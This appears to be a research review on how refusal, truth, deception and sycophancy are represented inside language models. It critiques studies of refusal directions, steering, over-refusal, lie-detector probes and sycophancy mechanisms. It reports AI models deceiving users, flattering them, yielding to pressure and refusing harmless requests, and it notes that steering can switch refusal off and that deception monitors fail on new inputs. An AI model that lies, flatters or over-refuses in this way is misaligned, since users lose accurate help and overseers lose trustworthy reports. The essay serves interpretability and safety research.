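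This is good evidence against a single refusal direction, but refusal could still be a single phenomenon with several mechanisms, just as two kidneys both filter blood. The method was also unlikely to find different kinds of refusal, because Wollschläger and colleagues trained all their directions on the same target replies. They acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

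### Eleven kinds of request

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, deliberately looked for variety. They assembled 11 sets of requests from four existing datasets:

- Six concern safety or content policy. They cover harmful requests in general (two sets, from different datasets), hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics, and professional advice that a model is not qualified to give.
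- Two concern things a model can't do. "Unsupported" requests need an ability it lacks, such as transcribing a recording, and "humanizing" requests treat it as a person.
- Two concern requests that are incomplete or have no determinate answer.
- One comes from XSTest, a dataset for studying over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests.

In each of three chat models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B), they computed a direction for each set from 32 requests that a model should decline and 32 ordinary ones.

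In Gemma, the cosines between these directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92 and were typically between 0.4 and 0.6. The directions fell into two groups, with the safety and XSTest directions in one and the directions for impossible or unclear requests in the other. Joad and colleagues conclude that different kinds of refusal correspond to distinct directions.

### What a cosine of 0.5 means

A cosine of 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees, is about thirty times what one would expect by chance in Gemma-2-9B, whose activations have 3,584 dimensions. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and two random directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of about ±1/√3584 ≈ ±0.017. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) compared a random direction with three meaningful ones in each of two similar-sized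 models and found no cosine larger than 0.042.

Suppose two directions of length one have a shared part, each also has its own part, and all three parts are perpendicular to one another. The cosine between the directions is the squared length of the shared part. If the cosine is 0.5, the shared part and each direction's own part have the same length, √0.5 ≈ 0.71.

However, the similarity need not have anything to do with refusal. Joad and colleagues computed ten of the 11 directions by subtracting averages over the same pool of ordinary requests, which by itself makes the directions alike. To see how much, put the average activations for three groups of requests equally far apart:

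- hate speech: (1, 0, 0)
- incomplete requests: (0, 1, 0)
- ordinary requests: (0, 0, 1)

The two refusal directions are (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). Their dot product is 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5. This is in the middle of the typical range, even though hate speech and incomplete requests are no closer to each other here than either is to ordinary requests.

The XSTest direction allows a fairer comparison, because XSTest has its own harmless requests, worded like harmful ones. Joad and colleagues label this set "over-refusal," but their appendix shows that its direction contrasts XSTest's harmful requests with its harmless ones. The direction's cosines range from 0.39 to 0.72 with the six safety directions, and from −0.06 to 0.24 with the four directions for impossible or unclear requests. The safety directions therefore share much that the common pool can't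 explain, but the evidence that they share much with directions for "I cannot" and "please clarify" is far weaker.

Noise can't account for the differences between the categories' directions, even though each group had only 32 requests. Joad and colleagues drew repeated samples from the same category, and the resulting directions had average cosines between 0.96 and 0.99 with one another. They also drew 100 non-overlapping samples from a pool of almost 20,000 requests, and the directions from these samples had an average cosine of 0.96 with the direction for the whole pool. Noise of this size would reduce a true cosine of 0.50 only to about 0.48.

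### Whether a model refuses

Joad and colleagues then steered the models along each direction and tested them on 200 requests, half that a model should decline and half that were harmless. They had chosen the requests so that the unsteered model refused 50 percent of each half. After strong steering along any of the 11 directions, Gemma refused at least 92 percent of the requests it should decline and at least 93 percent of the harmless ones. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single knob that turns refusal up whichever direction is used.

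When a model refuses almost everything, differences between the directions cannot be seen. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the near-identical results come from high steering strengths, and that the directions behave differently at moderate ones. At a strength of 60, compared with 100 in their main results, the direction for crimes made Gemma refuse every harmless request, while the direction for incomplete requests made it refuse 47 percent.

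The idea of a single knob can survive this, because some directions may just turn the knob less. If only the part that a direction shares with the crimes direction matters, then steering at strength 60 along a direction whose cosine with it is 0.41 should work like steering at 60 × 0.41 ≈ 25 along the crimes direction itself. Joad and colleagues' figures for Gemma make a rough check possible:

| Direction | Cosine with crimes | Strength | Strength × cosine | Harmless requests refused |
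| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete | 0.40 | 60 | 24 | 47% |
| Humanizing | 0.41 | 60 | 25 | 66% |
| Unsupported | 0.48 | 60 | 29 | 69% |
| Crimes | 1.00 | 30 | 30 | 66% |
| Indeterminate | 0.57 | 60 | 34 | 71% |

At the same strength, the four directions for impossible or unclear requests have about half the effect of the crimes direction, which fits the prediction from their cosines fairly well. This is better evidence for a shared control than the results at full strength, though it rests on five numbers from one model.

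The shared part of these directions may not be specific to refusal. Each direction is computed by subtracting the average activation for ordinary requests, so steering along any of them moves the activation away from what the model normally answers, and a model might decline anything that looks different enough from an ordinary request. Researchers could test this by computing a direction for requests that are strange but answerable, such as questions in archaic spelling. If steering along that direction also produced refusals, "away from ordinary requests" would describe the shared part better than "toward refusal."

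Qwen also had an exception to the single knob. Steering along the direction for incomplete requests barely changed its refusal rates, which stayed at about 50 percent for requests it should decline and 47 percent for harmless ones.

Steering shows only that a direction is enough to produce refusal. To find out what refusals normally depend on, Joad and colleagues also removed directions. Gemma's safety refusals depended heavily on a direction computed from safety requests, but its other refusals depended on it less. Without that direction, the model still declined between 34 and 45 percent of the humanizing, incomplete, indeterminate and unsupported requests it had declined before. If one mechanism produced all refusals, they should have depended on the direction about equally.

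### How a model refuses

Joad and colleagues' main interpretation is that the directions differ more in how the model refuses than in whether it does. For instance, steering Gemma along the humanizing direction produced replies about being an AI without feelings or a body, while steering along the incomplete direction produced replies like "I'm not sure what you mean," even when the request was clear.

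To measure this, they took 25 requests for each direction and had another language model sort the steered replies by the reason they gave. These were the most common reasons for five of the directions, with the share of replies that gave them:

| Direction | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crimes | safety, 88% | safety, 92% | safety, 100% |
| Humanizing | inability, 100% | safety, 48% | safety, 64% |
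| Unsupported | inability, 100% | unclear request, 40% | inability, 84% |
| Indeterminate | inability, 92% | safety, 48% | inability, 80% |
| Incomplete | unclear request, 76% | unclear request, 60% | no refusal, 60% |

The interpretation fits Gemma well but the other two models less well, since steering Llama along the humanizing or the indeterminate direction most often produced a safety refusal.

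The reasons might also reflect the topics of the original requests. Joad and colleagues found that every set covered many topics, so this is unlikely. They also rewrote the requests behind some directions to invite a different kind of refusal on the same topic, then steered Gemma along the new directions. When they rewrote safety requests as requests for something the model can't do, the number of replies citing inability rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Of the other five kinds of rewriting, three raised safety refusals from 26 to between 30 and 33, and two slightly lowered the number of replies of the intended kind. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusing, but only the first of the six results is strong evidence for this.

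They used sparse autoencoders to look for parts the directions share. For each set of requests, they ranked features by how much more often each was active on refused requests than on answered ones. Steering along the average of the top ten features again raised refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects. They then compared the top 1,000 of 16,384 features for each set. Depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 features appeared in all 11 lists. They call these a reusable core and describe the rest as specialized for particular styles and subjects.

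This overlap may be misleadingly large. Joad and colleagues recorded features at a single place in each prompt, where few would be active. A list of 1,000 could therefore include many features that are hardly ever active on either kind of request, and if the ranking breaks ties in the same order each time, the same ones would appear in every list. A better test would count only features whose activity clearly differs between the two kinds of request.

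The features' labels also depended on the examples. Joad and colleagues gave GPT-4 the texts on which each feature was most active and asked it for a label. One feature got a label about writing messages that harm the public when the texts came from all the datasets, but a label about unsupported kinds of media when they came only from requests the model could not fulfill. The feature may represent something both have in common, such as "a task I should not carry out," or it may respond to several unrelated things, in which case neither label describes it.

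### Refusing harmless requests

In Gemma, the change in activation when the model refuses a harmful request is mostly different from the change when it refuses a harmless one. Joad and colleagues measured each change by comparing refused and answered requests, once among harmful requests and once among harmless ones. If refusing always added the same vector *r*, both comparisons would give *r*, but the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.28. Noise doesn't explain the difference, because directions from separate samples had a cosine similarity of 0.86 when both came from harmful requests and 0.77 when both came from harmless ones.

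Part of the difference may come from the requests themselves, because the harmful requests a model answers are probably less obviously harmful than those it refuses. Comparing them therefore does not completely remove *h*. But *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports a similar pattern. A direction cleanly separated refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones, but the harmless requests the model refused overlapped with requests it answered.

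Zhao and colleagues found the opposite at the end of the prompt, where refused harmless requests lay closer to refused harmful ones. The studies used different models and measured closeness differently, so both results could be right. If over-refusal has its own mechanism, a user would still see much the same apology as when a model refuses a harmful request, but the triggers would differ. A harmless request might be refused because it contains alarming words, as in "How can I annihilate the bed bugs in my house?", while a harmful one is refused because of what it asks for.

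### Refusal across languages

Models refuse more reliably in some languages than in others, so researchers can compare languages to test whether a model can recognize harm without refusing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages. The refusal directions for different languages were approximately parallel, and adding a direction from one language made models refuse more in the others. But activations for harmful and harmless requests were less distinct from each other outside English. By one measure of separation, Llama 3.1 scored 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.24 in German, Thai and Chinese, although in Gemma 2 these languages scored nearly as high as English. Wang and colleagues think this weaker separation is a key reason for the uneven refusals.

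Kompella and Mahajan (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*. They compared English with five Indian languages in Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the middle layers, the harmfulness directions for English and the Indian languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, so the model seemed to detect harm in much the same way in all six. The change that accompanied a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction and was largest in the last layers. Kompella and Mahajan concluded that the model detects harm in every language but does not always refuse when it does.

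The two studies' findings agree more than their conclusions do, because Kompella and Mahajan also found a stronger harm signal in English. The late change is also less striking than it looks, because activations tend to grow from layer to layer anyway.

Their best evidence comes from steering. They took requests that the model had answered and added the harmfulness direction at every step while it wrote a new reply. The model then refused 65 percent of the harmful requests but only 4 percent of the harmless ones, and a random direction of the same size produced refusals about 13 percent of the time. So the harmfulness direction influences refusal even though it is perpendicular to the change that goes with refusing. One would expect this if recognizing harm is an earlier step that normally leads to refusal. A second model also had a late component that contributed to refusals. But that model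 did not write out its reasoning, and Kompella and Mahajan did not test whether its refusals develop over a reply in the same way.

### Does refusal depend on a persona?

Zhong and Li argue that refusal also depends on the character a model is playing. They computed a direction for a compliant persona and found that adding it made Llama and Qwen models refuse much less often. Projecting the direction back out at the same layer restored refusals, but projecting it out at an earlier layer did not. They conclude that a model's persona controls whether it expresses a refusal it has already computed.

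Most of this pattern follows from the order of the steps. If researchers add a vector and then remove everything along it at the same layer, they are left with nearly the original activation, so the model should refuse as it did before. Removing the direction at an earlier layer can't undo a later addition. In Llama, more than half of the steered replies were degenerate, which suggests that the steering disrupted the model in general. The results show that strong steering can interfere with refusal, but they are weak evidence that personas normally control it. A better test would measure the persona direction in ordinary conversations and see whether it predicts refusals when the requests stay the same.

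### Three descriptions of refusal

In the simplest description, refusal is one behavior with several styles. This description predicts that anything that makes a model more willing to refuse harmful requests will also make it more willing to refuse impossible or unclear ones, and that only the wording will vary. Joad and colleagues' steering results mostly fit this prediction. The description is harder to reconcile with their finding that safety refusals depend on a direction more than other refusals do, and with the differences between refusing harmful and harmless requests.

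Refusal could instead be a sequence in which a model recognizes harm, decides not to help, and then words its reply. This predicts that information about harm appears before information about the reply, and that one can change without the other. For example, a model might recognize harm and help anyway, or change its wording without changing its judgment. Zhao and colleagues' results fit the first two steps well, as do Kompella and Mahajan's. *HARC* (2026) starts from the same distinction and trains models so that their harmfulness and refusal directions work together, which makes their safety behavior more robust. There is much less evidence that deciding is separate from wording the reply, because the experiments have mostly compared a judgment about the request with the start of a reply. The refusal direction might represent the decision, the words or both.

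The sequence mainly changes the account of the mechanism, as replacing zymase with a chain of enzymes did. The same replies still count as refusals. The sequence also corrects a lumping error, since researchers had often used one direction to measure both harmfulness and refusal.

A broader description makes refusal part of a class of non-compliance that includes "I cannot" and "please clarify," and so changes which cases count. In one of Joad and colleagues' examples, someone asks where to take a friend for dinner, and the model asks what food the friend likes. Their automatic classifier labeled this a refusal, but the three people who checked its labels disagreed. The three agreed on 401 of 450 replies, and the other 49 were typically replies that asked for clarification or offered only partial help. The mechanism of refusal is therefore uncertain partly because it is unclear which replies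 a mechanism should explain.

If non-compliance is a single class, its members should share a mechanism. The model would have separate detectors for harm, missing information and missing abilities, and each would trigger a common process that stops the model from carrying out the task. Interfering with one detector should then affect one kind of reply, while interfering with the common process should affect them all. The mechanism could still be a sequence, with recognizing harm as one of several possible first steps.

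The steering results and shared features give this description some support, but the low cosines between the XSTest direction and the directions for impossible or unclear requests count against it. So does evidence of the kind Colaço asks for, which doesn't require looking inside a model. A model that has asked what food someone's friend likes will usually help once it is told, whereas a person who wants help with a crime can't normally get it by adding detail. The two kinds of reply stop under different conditions, which is a reason to describe them separately even if they share part of a mechanism.

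A better experiment would give every kind of request its own matched comparison. Researchers could pair each incomplete request with a completed version, each request to transcribe a recording with a request to summarize a written text, and each harmful request with a harmless one in similar words. If the resulting directions still had much in common in the late layers, the broader description would be much more convincing. If only the safety directions had much in common, "refusal" would be a better name than "non-compliance" for what those directions control.

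## When a failed search should change the description of the target

Researchers looked for a truth direction and a refusal direction, and in both cases found something messier. They now have to decide whether to improve their methods, accept a more complicated mechanism, or describe the behavior differently. Five questions can help, in this order:

1. Does the method find a component that is known to be there?
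2. Does the failure follow a pattern?
3. Do the proposed new phenomena differ in their features, or in the conditions that start and stop them?
4. Does the new description predict anything that researchers did not use to write it?
5. Does the work still answer the original question, or have the researchers openly dropped it?

The order matters because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones pointless. If a method can't find anything, its failures are not evidence about the description.

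### Checking the method

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, studied why models abandon correct answers. They asked two small models trivia questions and then pushed back with remarks such as "Are you sure?" Each model switched from a right answer to a wrong one a little over 40 percent of the time. Aamir and Bin Adil looked for a direction that distinguishes a model's activations just before it abandons a correct answer from those just before it keeps one.

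In an early sample of 52 conversations, they seemed to find such a direction, with an AUROC of 0.81. But each activation had 1,536 numbers, enough to separate almost any two groups in so small a sample. On questions they had not used to compute the direction, the score fell to 0.53. With more data, the best scores were 0.58 in one model and 0.55 in the other, well short of the 0.70 minimum they had set in advance for a useful direction. The same procedure scored 1.0 at detecting whether the user had pushed back at all.

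This control rules out a broken procedure, but it is easy to pass because the pushback is right there in the text. A procedure could pass it and still miss a fainter signal. Aamir and Bin Adil also looked in only one place. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) studied the same kind of switching and, by Aamir and Bin Adil's account, found that steering worked only through a few attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Aamir and Bin Adil's result gives good reason to doubt that a strong direction exists where they looked, but it is weak support for redescribing what giving in to pressure is.

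The test cases also have to contain the thing researchers are looking for. Cooney found that models trained to lie often did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said. When a lie detector fails on such a model, researchers can't tell whether the detector missed a lie or the model wasn't lying.

### Looking for a pattern

A probe that does well on some cases and badly on others may show where to divide the phenomenon, whereas equally poor results on every case give no hint about what is wrong.

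*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained five deception probes on examples with identical replies but different instructions, which told the model either to be honest or to deceive. On a new dataset built the same way, four of the probes scored above 0.95. On a role-playing dataset, where the deception was in the reply itself, none scored above 0.706. Perhaps "deception" covers two different things: being told to deceive and saying something deceptive. But another group's probe had scored 0.964 on the role-playing dataset in a 70-billion-parameter model, so the pattern may only reflect the size of the model.

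A flawed method can also produce a very clean pattern. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave models a secret number, 0 or 1, and rewarded them for telling it to an ally and giving a rival the wrong number. He trained a truth probe on conversations with allies and tested it on conversations with rivals. In one model it scored 0.006, almost perfectly backward. With allies, the true number and the number the model should give are always the same, so the training data could not determine which of them the probe would track. The low score therefore does not show that the model loses the true number when it lies. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.0. Although that probe had about twice as many examples, its score shows that the information was still there.

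### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a search has failed, and a researcher considers three explanations, exactly one of which is true. Before looking at how the search failed, she gives each a probability. She also estimates how likely each explanation makes a patterned failure and a uniform one. (The remaining probability covers other results.)

| Explanation | Prior | Patterned failure if true | Uniform failure if true |
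| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak method | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Distributed mechanism | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Wrong description | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

If the failure is patterned, she multiplies each prior by the number next to it and gets 0.035 for a weak method, 0.09 for a distributed mechanism and 0.14 for a wrong description. She then divides each result by their sum, 0.265, to get probabilities of 13, 34 and 53 percent. If the failure is uniform, the same calculation gives 44 percent for a weak method, 47 percent for a distributed mechanism and 8 percent for a wrong description.

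The result depends heavily on the inputs. Here is what happens to the probabilities after a patterned failure if she changes one input at a time, scaling the other priors to fit where necessary:

| Change | Weak method | Distributed mechanism | Wrong description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13% | 34% | 53% |
| Prior for a wrong description is 0.05 | 23% | 58% | 19% |
| Weak methods give patterned failures half the time | 43% | 22% | 35% |
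| Distributed mechanisms give patterned failures half the time | 9% | 56% | 35% |
| Prior for a weak method is 0.10 | 3% | 38% | 59% |

Jayabahu's experiment is a reason to take the third row seriously. In the last row, the method has already found a known component, which helps less than one might expect because the pattern had already made a weak method unlikely. Finding a known component matters more after a uniform failure, but it mostly raises the probability of a distributed mechanism, from 47 to 73 percent. The probability of a wrong description rises only from 8 to 13 percent.

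Nobody has counted how often wrong descriptions lead to patterned failures, so a researcher should not treat 53 percent as a measurement. The calculation is useful for seeing which of her guesses her conclusion depends on. Even with the original inputs, she has a reason to test a new description but not yet to adopt one.

### Testing the new description

A difference between components does not justify a new description unless there is also a difference in features or conditions, for the reasons Colaço gives. The new description should also pass Lakatos's test by correctly predicting what happens in cases nobody has tried. For example, someone who splits deception into instructed and spoken kinds should be able to predict which probes will fail on a new dataset.

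A description can pass both tests and still concern something other than what people wanted to know, as happened in research on fighting among caged rodents. To guard against this, Colaço recommends that researchers record how they describe their target, state which features they could drop without changing the target, and look for evidence that would support one description but not the other. A team looking for a lie detector could write down, before it trains a probe, whether a false line in a play counts as a lie. If it later settles for detecting false statements, it can tell its readers that it has changed the question.

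### Sycophancy: agreement and praise

Sycophancy in a language model is excessive agreement with the user or excessive flattery. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether agreement and flattery are one phenomenon. They used nine datasets of simple arithmetic and factual claims, in which a user says something like "I believe 18 − 12 = 5" and asks what the model thinks. They kept only questions that a model reliably answered correctly when the user gave no opinion. They then varied whether the user was right, whether the reply agreed, and whether it contained praise such as "You are brilliant." They classed agreement with a false claim as sycophantic and agreement with a true one as genuine.

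Each behavior's direction is the average activation for replies that showed the behavior minus the average for the other replies. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25, the cosine had fallen to about 0.07. The praise direction's cosine with each of the other two stayed below 0.2 throughout.

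Steering along each direction mostly changed only the behavior it came from. These are the average changes across layers in Qwen3-30B, in percentage points:

| Direction | Change in its own behavior | Largest change in another |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |

The separation was less clean in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where steering along the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points and another behavior by 7.9. The effects were also smaller on harder questions about common misconceptions. Strong steering against sycophantic agreement reduced the rate at which Qwen agreed with false claims on these questions only from 49.8 to 45.3 percent.

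Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the three behaviors have separate representations that researchers can steer independently. For the two kinds of agreement, there is a simpler explanation. Suppose the model represents whether a reply agrees with the user, as a vector *a*, and whether it is true, as a perpendicular vector *t*:

| | True reply | False reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agrees | *a* + *t* (genuine agreement) | *a* − *t* (sycophantic agreement) |
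| Disagrees | −*a* + *t* | −*a* − *t* |

If all four kinds of reply are equally common, subtracting the average of the other three from each kind of agreement gives directions along *a* + *t* and *a* − *t*. Their cosine is

(|*a*|² − |*t*|²) / (|*a*|² + |*t*|²)

The cosine falls from 0.99 when *t* is 7 percent as long as *a* to 0.07 when it is 93 percent as long. So the two directions would separate as the model computes what is true, even if it had no special representation of sycophancy.

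This also explains the steering results. Adding *a* − *t* pushes the model toward agreeing and toward saying something false. If the user is wrong, both pushes favor the user's answer. If the user is right, the pushes oppose each other, so genuine agreement hardly changes. Researchers could test this explanation by computing a truth direction from statements that involve no user, removing it, and checking whether the two kinds of agreement still look different.

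The evidence that praise is separate is stronger because it has no comparable alternative explanation. But the researchers added the praise to the replies, and they measured the effect of steering by having the model complete the phrase "you are." If a general tendency to please normally triggers both agreement and praise, this design could have missed it.

Some evidence suggests that praise also occurs under its own conditions. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) measured how often models praise users more than their contribution and expected ability warrant. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41.9 percent of replies about moral reasoning but only 0.3 percent of replies about chemistry. But to show that praise and agreement occur under different conditions, researchers would need to measure both on the same questions in the same models.

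### Later work on sycophancy

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, had users take opposite positions in separate conversations, such as that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. On some topics, Llama-3-8B agreed with both sides, 93 percent of the time on average. He computed a direction from the difference between disagreeing and agreeing, and steering along it cut this agreement by 89 percent. Steering also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14 percent, although the model had agreed with these just as often before steering.

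The two-part explanation fits this result. Steering weakens agreement in general, but the model's knowledge of the Earth still supports the same answer, while nothing else supports its agreement about cats. Buchan also used how readily the model agreed with both sides of 25 topics to predict how much steering would affect 12 new ones. His predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with the results.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose a different redescription. They argue that a model that adopts a user's false belief is treating it like any new information in a conversation, but giving it too much weight. They added false claims to factual questions and varied the source of the claims. Four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed claims from apparently credible sources far more often than claims from the user. Telling the models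 that the user would see the answer, rather than only a private grader, made little difference.

The researchers then selected 1,000 of the billions of weights in each of two small models, expecting their removal to reduce sycophancy, and set them to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of answers that changed under user pressure fell from 57 to 38 percent. The model also became less responsive to reliable sources, even when they were right and it had been wrong, while its other abilities changed little. The reduced responsiveness to reliable sources counts as a successful prediction because the researchers had used no examples of such sources to choose the weights. When they chose weights again using only reliable-source examples, 39 percent were the same as before in Llama and 30 percent in Qwen, compared with about 1 percent for a task that only required recalling facts.

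These results are good evidence that factual sycophancy shares part of its mechanism with useful updating. It shares only part, since choosing the sycophancy weights again from fresh sycophancy examples gave 85 percent of the same weights in Llama and 70 percent in Qwen. The private-grader result doesn't show that approval is irrelevant, because a model that learned to agree because people rewarded agreement might keep agreeing when there is nobody to please.

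Removing the weights did not consistently reduce overly positive feedback or other social forms of sycophancy, which supports separating praise from factual agreement. The best current redescription makes this separation and treats agreeing with a user's false claim as a case of giving a claim too much weight. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) also supports this redescription, because vectors for general roles such as "skeptic" rivaled vectors made specifically to reduce sycophancy.

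### Verdicts on truth and refusal

Researchers should keep describing the best directions as tracking "truth" for simple facts, provided the model is not playing a role in which a false claim is correct. The methods clearly work on simple facts. The failures in conversation follow a pattern, but "correct according to the role" should not replace "true" until it predicts new reversals. Some of the failures may also come from the training data. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested lie detectors on 8,916 replies from models playing characters such as conspiracy theorists, and found them "far from reliable." They call for training data that separates truth from other properties, which went together in Jayabahu's conversations with allies. Calling these directions "belief" or "honesty" goes well beyond the evidence.

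Researchers already have enough evidence to stop using one direction to measure both harmfulness and refusal. The case for redescribing refusal itself is weaker. "I won't," "I can't" and "please clarify" may share a late step, but they stop under different conditions, and nobody has yet run the matched comparisons that would show how much they share. Until someone does, researchers should report them separately and use "refusal" only for replies that decline to help.

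### When the practical category has no single mechanism

Firefighters need the category "fire" even though water puts out burning wood and spreads burning oil, because both can burn down a house. Similarly, someone who relies on a model's financial advice needs to know whether the model is lying, whichever internal process produced the lie. A company that sets a refusal policy has to decide which requests its model should decline, and it can't get the answer from discoveries about directions.

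People may also experience something as one thing when separate mechanisms produce it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 participants rated conversations with chatbots. The ratings fell into three groups (uncritical agreement, eagerness to please, and excitement), with correlations between 0.27 and 0.62. The researchers interpret these as aspects of a single trait. However, in the study that produced these correlations, some of the chatbots were instructed to be both agreeable and flattering, which would make the ratings rise together even if the mechanisms were separate. The scale is still useful to a company that wants to know how people perceive its chatbot.

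The opposing argument is that a monitor built for a category with no stable basis will fail on new inputs. Shapira and colleagues trained a probe to detect sycophancy when users suggested a wrong answer, and it was right 99 percent of the time. When users instead disputed the model's answer or gave an argument for their own view, the probe's accuracy fell to about 51 percent, no better than guessing. It still ranked sycophantic replies above others fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.82, so a new cutoff would have helped. But the company would have needed examples of the new kind of pressure to choose that cutoff, and it might not have known this.

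*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) therefore advises organizations to decide which kinds of deception worry them most and use a probe suited to each. On ten datasets, a standard deception probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe raised this to 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797. The last figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. Specialized probes could also miss a kind of deception nobody had anticipated.

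An organization can use the broad category to test its monitors and the narrower ones to build them. For testing, it would collect examples of everything people would call a lie, including kinds that are new to its probes, and report results for each kind separately, since a good average can hide a complete failure on one. It should not assume that a component that helps detect a behavior will also help control it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that this assumption failed for deception.

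A company should also test related behaviors it wants to keep. When Shapira and colleagues told models not to defer to users, the models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. A company that measured only sycophancy would have counted the change as an improvement.
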